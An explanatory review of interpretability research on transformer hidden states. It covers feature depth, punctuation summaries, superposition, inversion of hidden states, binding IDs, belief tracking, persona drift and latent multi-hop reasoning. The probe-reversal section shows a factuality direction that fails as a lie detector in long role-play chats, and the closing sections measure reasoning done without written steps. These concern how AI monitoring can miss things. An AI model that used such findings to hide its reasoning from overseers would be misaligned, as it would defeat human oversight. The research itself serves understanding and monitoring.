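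Activations in the top layers shift toward encoding the next word because the last layer's output goes only to the vocabulary matrix. Information about mood or setting is useless at the last layer unless it affects the next token, so training does not push the model to preserve it. Later layers still apply attention to the middle layers' output, and researchers mostly look for unspoken reasoning in the middle layers.

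The depth at which sentiment is most readable varies between models. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), it was 50% to 67% in standard models but 86% or later in models trained to imitate reasoning models, though the comparison covered only five models. The exact peak can also mean very little when scores are nearly perfect, because tiny differences then decide which layer scores highest. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) studied six Llama and Gemma models on texts full of emotional keywords. Probes on attention outputs peaked at 43% to 75% depth and probes on MLP outputs at 43% to 97%, but all of them reached an AUROC of at least 0.998.

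A model does not necessarily use a feature at every layer where a probe can read it. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports patching experiments with prompts that ask for a sentence of a given length. Patches at the token for the unit of length, such as "words", changed the output's length from about layer 4 to layer 18. Anything still encoded about length at that position in later layers had no effect.

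### Summaries at commas and periods

A comma has little meaning of its own, but the activations at its position can draw on all the preceding text. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a period is the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. If a model computes the sentence's overall meaning there, later positions can retrieve it without processing the individual words again.

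Tigges and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B with short stories in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and the text ends with "John feels very", so the model should prefer "excited" to "nervous". They patched in values from a story with the opposite preferences, and kept the attention weights fixed so that later columns drew on the same positions as before. Patching the words before the commas reduced the gap between the two answers by 38%, patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, and patching both reduced it by 75%. The commas therefore carried about as much of the relevant information as the words they summarised.

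The summaries mattered more when the preferences were further from the question. When the question came soon after the preferences, patching the periods had 29% of the effect of patching the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, this rose to 115%. Punctuation also mattered in real film reviews. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at commas alone, accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half of the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere. In the party stories, some of the information also collected at the second mention of "John", and a model might keep track of people over a longer conversation in a similar way.

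*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) found that deleting articles, commas and other minor tokens lowered scores on knowledge and long-text benchmarks. This evidence is less direct than patching, because deletion also makes the text less normal, which could itself lower scores.

Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models on puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the states above periods and question marks to zero, one layer at a time, and called punctuation necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed. They also tried setting all the other states to zero, and called punctuation sufficient if accuracy stayed high. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of 24 layers of a DeepSeek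 model, and in none of Gemma's. High accuracy with nearly everything else deleted is stronger evidence than a collapse, which may partly reflect general damage from the zeros. They suggest that the difference between models may come from the length of the context window or from the way Gemma was trained.

Training puts little pressure on a transformer to summarize the whole conversation in the column above the last token. Only that column can attend to all of the text, and the next token is computed directly from it, but it has to contain only the information that bears on that next token. When the user asks which language Ana should learn, the last column has to encode "Portuguese" but not the visa advice. If the user asks about visas later, the new columns can attend to the earlier ones.

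### More features than dimensions

Vectors of 4,096 numbers allow at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need to represent many more features than that. With superposition, the model represents the extra features by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which causes some interference between features. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

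Two dimensions are enough for three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two feature directions is about −0.5. The state is the sum of the directions of the active features. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero, as ReLU does.

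| Active features | State | Dot products with a, b, c | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it is recovered exactly. When two are active, both are correctly recovered, but at half strength. When three are active, their directions cancel and the readings are all zero.

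Interference is much weaker in higher dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 for $d = 4{,}096$. If 100 features with random directions are active at strength 1, together they typically shift the reading of any other feature by about $\sqrt{100}/64 \approx 0.16$. A feature of strength 1 is still easy to distinguish from this interference, even if the model has directions for many times more than 4,096 features.

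The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku show this kind of packing on a small scale. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The similarity between two counts' vectors is high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again at still greater distances. They attribute this ripple to interference from fitting many values into few dimensions. Counts are an easy case because each token has exactly one.

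Superposition also complicates interventions, because deleting one feature's direction removes a little of every feature that overlaps with it. Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a part of the state belongs to one feature alone. They consider their deletion test safer than most because the count is active almost all the time, so other features have less chance to share its dimensions.

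### Does one hidden state determine the whole text?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last position, which seems to mean that hidden states lose no information about the text. A function is injective if it never maps two inputs to the same output.

The proof takes two texts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the distance between their final states $r$ as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

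$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

The parts of a transformer are smooth enough that $g$ is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in. A single setting of the weights that separates the two texts rules out the first case. For example, an attention head can make the last position copy the first token at which they differ. Random starting weights therefore separate the texts with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, doesn't push the weights into the set where $g$ is zero. Only finitely many texts fit in a context window, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

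They then compared the final states of 100,000 real texts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two identical. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

The theorem applies to exact real numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), which extends this line of work, notes that its own assumptions exclude low-precision training. With finite precision, some long texts must share a hidden state, because there are more possible texts than possible states. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a hidden state has 24,576 bits, and 1,450 tokens at 17 bits each take up slightly more than that. Most texts of that length, however, would be gibberish that nobody will ever type.

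Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered texts from hidden states. Working from left to right, their method runs the model on candidate tokens at each position and keeps the one that reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 it recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the model's weights and the states at every position. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for future work. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. A wider and longer search raised this to 97.5%, at 27.5 seconds per token.

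None of this shows that the model can use everything its states determine. The theorem applies even to an untrained network with random weights, which can't do anything useful with a text. It may also apply to the model's output, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to next-token probabilities. If the extension is right, the exact probabilities after a long novel identify every word of it, through differences far too small to matter to a reader.

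*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) separates keeping information from using it. Let $T$ be the text so far, $S$ a summary of it such as the last hidden state, and $X$ the next token. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X; T) = I(X; S) + I(X; T \mid S)$$

The last term measures the information the summary has lost. If the state determines the text, this term is zero for trained and untrained networks alike. They then differ only in how well the remaining computation uses the state.

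When a probe fails, the information is still present, as Nikolaou and colleagues conclude, but the model may be unable to extract it. The recovery methods run the whole network repeatedly to test candidate words. The model's later layers can't do this, and they have only a limited number of steps.

The activations for different texts may also differ partly along directions that have little effect on the prediction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) compared the directions in which the states of different prompts differ with the directions that most affect the next-token prediction. On a scale where 1 means the two coincide, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. This result comes from a single-author preprint. It also concerns only the next token, so a direction that has little effect by this measure could still affect later tokens.

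## How does the state keep track of people, facts and roles over a conversation?

Suppose the user in the Lisbon chat also mentions that Ann lives in Paris and Bo in Rome. The model has to encode who lives where, as well as the two people and two cities. If it only added together a direction for each person and each city, "Ann lives in Rome and Bo in Paris" would give the same total. Researchers use the term "binding" for the problem of storing who has which property. The model can get Ann's city only from this text, so the pairing must be in the activations.

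### Ann in Paris, Bo in Rome

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives a name and its property the same abstract label, a binding ID. They found that this label is a vector, which the model adds to the vector for the word:

$$\text{Ann: } f_E(\text{Ann}) + b_E(0) \qquad \text{Paris: } f_A(\text{Paris}) + b_A(0)$$

$$\text{Bo: } f_E(\text{Bo}) + b_E(1) \qquad \text{Rome: } f_A(\text{Rome}) + b_A(1)$$

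The $f$ vectors encode the words and the $b$ vectors encode the IDs, with separate versions for entities ($E$) and attributes ($A$). When the user asks where Bo lives, the model retrieves the city whose ID matches Bo's, which is Rome.

To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the two attribute IDs, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, by averaging over many texts to cancel out the effects of particular words. Adding this difference to the state above "Paris" and subtracting it from the state above "Rome" swaps the IDs without changing the cities. The model should then place Ann in Rome. The researchers ran the experiment on LLaMA 30B with sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and measured how often the model gave the original answers.

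| Intervention | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the attributes' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Exchanging both sets of labels made names and attributes match again. If the intervention had only damaged the states, doing it twice should have made the results worse.

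Binding IDs also carry over between tasks. In texts with three people, IDs taken from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for IDs from the task being tested and 0.33 for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model bound facts differently.

The IDs seem to encode the order in which things appear. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a part of the state that encodes whether an entity comes first, second or later, and changing it changed which attribute the model retrieved. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which tested nine models on ten tasks, reports that when there are many entities, retrieving by order works at the beginning and end of a context but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models also rely on a lexical mechanism, which finds the attribute through the name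 bound to it, and on a reflexive one, which points directly to the attribute.

### Lookbacks and what characters believe

A story can require a model to track what each character knows as well as what is true. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used such stories in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

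They found that Llama-3-70B answers in two main stages:

1. While the model reads the story, the state above "coffee" collects labels for the second character and the second object. It also has a label for "coffee" itself, as the second drink.
2. When the question arrives, the last column collects the labels for Carla and the cup. Attention matches them with the labels above "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". A further attention step uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

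Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The labels stored beside the drink are like an address, and the copies in the last column are a pointer to it.

Activation patching provides evidence for the intermediate label. In a second story, Carla acts first and pours tea. The researchers copied the state above this story's last token into the run on the original story. If that state already contained the answer, the output would change to "tea". When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the output was "beer", which answers neither story's question. The copied state contained "first drink", and the model retrieved the first drink of the original story. The patch produced "tea" only after layer 56.

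When a story includes a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model uses a third lookback to update what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues located this lookback by patching, but because the stories had only two characters, they could not determine exactly what information it retrieves. Each experiment used 80 short stories that the model already answered correctly. They found similar mechanisms in two other models, but these results don't show how well lookbacks work with ten people over fifty turns.

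### When the facts change

If the user later says that Ann has moved to Madrid, the model can't overwrite the state above "Paris", because old columns never change. It could compute an up-to-date summary at the end of the new sentence, or it could leave the two facts where they are and combine them only when someone asks where Ann lives.

For objects in boxes, the evidence favours the second possibility. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. They trained probes on the state above the last token of a query such as "Box 1 contains the". Probes for whether an object was in Box 1 had an accuracy near 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12). The model had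 worked out the contents of Box 1, but the probes could not read a complete inventory at that position. Probes at the earlier instructions also failed to find the updated contents of the boxes involved.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by patching. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and an instruction then swaps the contents. When asked about Box R, the model redirects the search from R's binding ID to S's and retrieves "sock" from the original description. Patches at the end of the swap instruction had only a limited effect, mostly on the box in question, while patches at the answer position had a stronger effect for all the boxes. The state therefore contains information about the swap before the question, but the model completes most of the update afterwards.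 They tested four Gemma and Llama models, only on simple swaps.

Working out the answer late can cause errors. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles removal by tagging the object as removed, without tying the tag to a particular box. This works as long as each object occurs once. But when the hat was in Box 3 and the instruction was to remove the hat from Box 0, the 13B model wrongly dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the tag at the best layer brought the missing object back in 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively, so the tag explains much of the problem. When an object was removed and then put back, the larger model almost never failed, but the smaller one failed in 62% of cases.

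Transformers can learn to compute a complete updated state when training rewards it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after every move in a sequence. The models did not appear to apply the moves one at a time. Instead, they combined neighbouring moves into longer ones:

$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

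Each layer can double the number of moves that a hidden state summarises, so eight moves need three layers. Some models first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, then worked out the rest by combining moves in the same way. These models generally did worse on long sequences. The probing and patching results fit both methods but don't prove that the models follow them exactly. The paper also leaves open whether models do anything similar with ordinary language.

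Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because their instructions name the objects, so a model can find the answer by looking back at the text. The training objective may matter too, because the permutation models had to output the complete order after every move, which ordinary training largely doesn't require.

### Probabilities over hidden causes

A running summary is more useful when something unseen affects every next word. The standard mathematical example is a hidden Markov model, a process that switches at random between modes and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the mode. (The modes are usually known as hidden states, but they belong to the process, not to the transformer.) An observer sees only the tokens. The belief state $b_t$ is the probability of each mode given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, and Bayes' rule updates it:

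$$b_t(j) \propto P(x_t \mid j) \sum_i P(j \mid i)\, b_{t-1}(i)$$

Suppose a writer is either calm or angry and uses an exclamation mark in 10% of calm sentences and 50% of angry ones. If both moods are equally likely at first, one exclamation mark raises the probability of anger to 83%. If the mood has a 10% chance of changing between sentences, an exclamation mark in the next sentence raises that probability to 94%.

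*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained small transformers on such processes and found that a linear map recovers the belief state from the residual stream:

$$W h_t + c \approx b_t$$

One process had three modes, so each belief state, which assigns a probability to each mode, is a point in a triangle. The belief states that can occur form a fractal, and the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the model's activations. The training data contained only tokens, so the model had to learn to infer the modes.

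The result extends to full-sized language models, at least on artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with output from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, linear probes explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief states. Patching and steering within the part of the activations the probes identified left predictions about as good as usual, while control interventions made them much worse.

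*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) came closer to ordinary language by training a model on natural-looking text shaped by a hidden variable with eight values arranged in a ring. The model's activations linearly encoded a noisier version of the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those values. A control model could predict the current value better than chance but did not encode these probabilities well, so predicting a hidden variable is weaker evidence than matching the whole distribution.

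Researchers could calculate the correct belief state in all three experiments because they chose the hidden process. Nobody knows the process behind a real conversation, so there is no correct distribution to compare with the activations.

### Who the user is

The user's age or education could be a hidden variable that affects a conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a chatbot interface that displayed what probes inferred about the user and let the user change it. Nineteen people tried it while asking for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

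The probes read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reached the same range without a language model, using a simple classifier that saw only short sequences of words and characters from the user's messages. The messages came from role-played users, whose wording revealed the attributes. High probe accuracy on such data can't establish that the model forms a representation of its user, although it doesn't rule that out. A better test would use conversations in which the attribute can be inferred only by combining several facts.

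*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extended this kind of probing to 13 attributes in three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compressed the hidden state into a smaller "user vector" with little loss of probe accuracy. Information about the user therefore takes up little room in the state, but this result doesn't show whether the state represents more about the user than their choice of words.

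### The assistant's character and its drift

Developers train a chatbot to write as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B linked to this default persona. States far along the direction go with typical assistant behaviour, and those at the other end go with other characters. Users can deliberately push a model away from the assistant end, but it can also drift away without being pushed. Conversations about therapy or philosophy caused most of the drift, while coding sessions stayed stable.

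In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024), cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. The paper also cites an explanation from nostalgebraist, who argues that training never coherently defines the assistant, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. On this view, a long and unusual conversation provides new evidence about which character is speaking.

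### A factuality direction that reverses

A change of character can affect what a probe appears to measure. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. The probe read the state above the word "Yes" or "No" and gave it a score $\phi$. They measured how well the probe separated the answers with a margin:

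$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the other answer. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, the question subtracts 3.

After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and two example questions received wrong answers, the first version of the probe scored false answers to basic science questions higher than true ones. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which was true, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to its training data. It then had to identify true answers in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

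The improved probe still reversed during longer conversations. In one, the chatbot discusses its own consciousness; in another, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on science questions fell only from 99% to 95% in each conversation.

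Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model itself appeared to make the claims. It made little difference whether Gemma wrote the replies or the researchers supplied them from a script.

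The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4B version. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because the model answered the subtler questions unreliably even without a preceding conversation. They tested few conversations and read the states after the model had answered, so the experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction caused the answers. In separate steering tests, however, the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

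A probe trained on short texts may therefore fail as a lie detector in a long chat, because it can score a false claim as factual once the model is playing a character who would make that claim. Testing the probe on basic science questions halfway through the chat might not reveal the problem, since the probe kept working on those questions.

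## How many reasoning steps can a model take before it writes anything?

When the user in the Lisbon chat asks which language Ana should learn, the answer depends on two facts: Lisbon is in Portugal, and people in Portugal speak Portuguese. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Each fact lookup is a hop, and "Portugal", the unstated answer that links the two, is the bridge entity. A model does latent reasoning if it looks up both facts in its activations without writing the bridge entity. But the chatbot could also answer "Portuguese" without this reasoning, because "Lisbon" and "Portuguese" occur together in many texts and training can link them directly.

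Researchers testing latent reasoning therefore forbid a written chain of thought and try to rule out such direct links. In these tests, the best models of 2024 could make two hops on some topics but almost never on others. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to manage four or five.

### One question, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through six LLaMA and Pythia models. Here the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The two columns of the grid that matter most are the one above "Imagine", where the model first has enough text to identify the performer, and the one above "is", where it has to produce the answer. The researchers used Patchscopes to translate the hidden states in both columns into words, and recorded the lowest layer at which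 each entity appeared.

To find where information passes from one column to the other, they also blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time, checked whether the output changed, and searched the last column for the bridge entity. The table gives the average layers for LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32.

| Event | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
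| Bridge entity readable above "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information reaches the column above "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Answer readable above "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model succeeds, the events happen in the order that step-by-step reasoning requires. However, across the six models, the bridge entity was readable above "Imagine" in only 41% to 78% of cases, so the models may answer some questions in another way. The layer numbers are also approximate, because Patchscopes runs the copied state through further layers, which could complete the first hop and make it seem to happen earlier than it did. Edits to the state, such as the swap of Texas for California in Claude Haiku 3.5, give more direct evidence that a model uses a bridge entity.

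### Hopping too late

Every layer has its own weights, so layer 25 may be unable to retrieve a fact that layer 10 can. If the model identifies Lennon only at layer 25, it may already have passed the layers that could retrieve his wife's name. Biran and colleagues propose this as a common cause of failure. The right-hand column of the table is consistent with their explanation, since in the wrong answers information leaves "Imagine" before the bridge entity is readable there.

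The other models support the idea less clearly. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes. The attention-blocking test also used a looser criterion for wrong answers, counting any change in the output, which may have made the information seem to move earlier.

A technique called back-patching tests the explanation by intervention:

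1. Run the model on the question and save the state at one position after a high layer.
2. Run the same question again and, at the same position, overwrite the state after a lower layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

The saved state passes through some of the layers a second time. Biran and colleagues tried this on questions the model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly when asked separately. In 32% to 66% of these cases, depending on the model and the position, moving the state between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

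Those percentages are upper limits, because a single working pair of layers was enough to count as a success. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so a few successes may be luck. The pattern of successes is more convincing than their number. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the word "is" worked best when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, which left the most layers for the lookup.

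Late hops are one cause of failure. Pan and colleagues describe research showing another, in which the bridge entity scored higher than the final answer in the upper layers. In that case the model has identified "John Lennon" but does not get from him to the final answer.

### A small model that climbs one level per layer

Nobody has a complete account of how a large model answers a two-hop question, but in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out most of the algorithm used by a small model trained on one task. Their transformer has six layers and 1.2 million parameters. The prompt lists a tree's edges in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes each, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

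Suppose the edges include 7→3, 3→12 and 12→5, the root is 7 and the goal is 5. The correct first step is 3, but the root may have another child, and nothing about either child shows which one leads to 5. Searching backwards is easier, because every node has only one parent. The model does this before it writes anything:

1. In layer 1, attention copies each parent into the column of its child, so the column for 12 in the edge 3→12 also encodes 3. The goal, 5, goes into the last column.
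2. In layer 2, attention in the last column finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies its parent, 12.
3. In layer 3, the same operation finds the edge that ends in 12 and copies 3. Since 3 is a child of the root, the model writes 3.

Each layer after the first moves one edge up the tree, so a six-layer model can move up at most five edges. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with its output from a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the layer writes only that node, the swap should not reduce the model's performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

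On longer paths, the last two layers behaved differently and the swaps led to confident errors. For these paths, the model uses other columns as working memory. It climbs from other nodes in those columns at the same time, then joins the pieces in the last column. As a fallback, it checks which children of the current node are dead ends. A transformer can therefore solve some problems with more steps than it has layers, if it can work on separate parts in parallel. The question about Lennon's wife doesn't allow this, because the model can't look for a spouse until it has identified the performer. Writing out the steps raises the limit. For example, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes one-layer transformers that learn the tree task by writing the backward path first.

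### Ruling out shortcuts

The tree model can't have memorised the answer, because it sees each tree for the first time, but a language model may have read about the people in a question many times. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right because the actress's name often appears near "United States", or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

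To prevent the first kind of shortcut, Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared in the same document. To guard against guessing, they asked each question again without the starting entity ("In the year the person was born...") and discarded it if the model still answered correctly. They also discarded cases where the model wrote out the intermediate answer. Of the remaining questions, they counted only those for which the model answered both hops correctly when asked separately. A model's score is the share of these questions it gets right.

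On a similar set of questions built without these precautions, the models' average score was about three times as high. In an earlier dataset about celebrities, the starting entity and the answer appeared together in a public training corpus for 85% of the questions.

Success depended mainly on the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge was a country and 5.7% when it was a year, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and 6.7%. GPT-4o scored only 7.6% overall, compared with 92.8% when it could write out its steps. The overall score is low partly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country, so the country scores are based on few questions.

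Yang and colleagues suspect that models handle countries better because training texts connect facts about countries more often. When they applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, they could read the bridge entity more often in questions about countries than in questions about years. This suggests that many of the failures begin at the first hop.

### Invented facts

Nobody can search the full training data of most commercial models, so any filter may miss some shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They taught four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, that a character called Russ is married to Hay and, in separate documents, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

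The training data contained 693 such pairs of facts, with each fact worded 30 ways. For 450 pairs, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the single facts and usually combined them when they could write out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy on the two-hop questions was no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure the probability of the correct city, it was about the same as that of a random city.

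Looking up the first fact in too late a layer doesn't seem to explain why the model fails to combine two facts. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the lookups could happen in the right order. Performance stayed close to chance. They also trained the model to represent the bridge entity, which links the two facts, at layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions, but not for new ones.

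The models did better in three other settings:

| Where the model gets the two facts | Two-hop result without written steps |
|---|---|
| Two invented facts, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Two invented facts, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Two invented facts, in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs | Above chance |
| One invented fact from fine-tuning, one real fact from original training | About 20% on average |

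The second row is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on text where Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together can learn to link Russ directly to Showing. When both facts are in the prompt, the model has to connect them, but it can use attention to read them from the prompt instead of retrieving them from its weights.

The last row is the best evidence that latent two-hop reasoning exists. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of that language. No text had linked the person with the creator. The 20% is more impressive than it looks, because the model knew the real fact in only about 65% of cases. Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one real fact helps so much. They suggest that training on separate facts may produce one vector for "Hay" as an answer and another for "Hay" as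 the subject of a question, so the result of one lookup doesn't work as input to the next. Writing the name down solves this, because the written word enters the model again as ordinary input.

### Four or five hops in GPT-6 Astra

Newer models do better on real facts. On questions compiled by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% of two-hop and 7% of three-hop questions without written steps. Gemini 3 Pro, released later, correctly answered 60% and 34%. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 7.6% because the questions differ, and Yang and colleagues showed how much the type of question matters.

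In September 2026, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote 24 prompts, ran each at least 20 times and collected 540 answers per model. He instructed the models to answer immediately, without any reasoning. In one question, the model has to name a famous physicist whose first name shares three letters with a grain. To find the grain, it has to identify a country from a description of its flag and then recall the country's national drink. Astra was right every time and Sol in 5% of attempts.

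Another question is which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the namesake of a capital city's airport, and the model has to identify that capital by way of a river and a birthplace. Subramani shortened the question one step at a time by supplying the intermediate answers.

| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
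|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

The difference between 62% and 70% could easily be chance, but the drop from 62% to 20% is too large to be explained that way. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the difficulty probably comes from the extra reasoning step.

Subramani estimates that Astra can take roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and that Sol can take two or three. He says the test is unsystematic, its tasks are unrealistic, and the hop counts in his charts may be off by one. We also can't infer much about other questions from twenty samples of one question. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Both models scored zero on a cipher they had to decode from a single example.

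### Measuring no-CoT reasoning in minutes

Counting hops works only for questions with a clear chain of facts. A broader measure is the no-CoT time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time when it must answer at once. Researchers collect tasks of different lengths and fit a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

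$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

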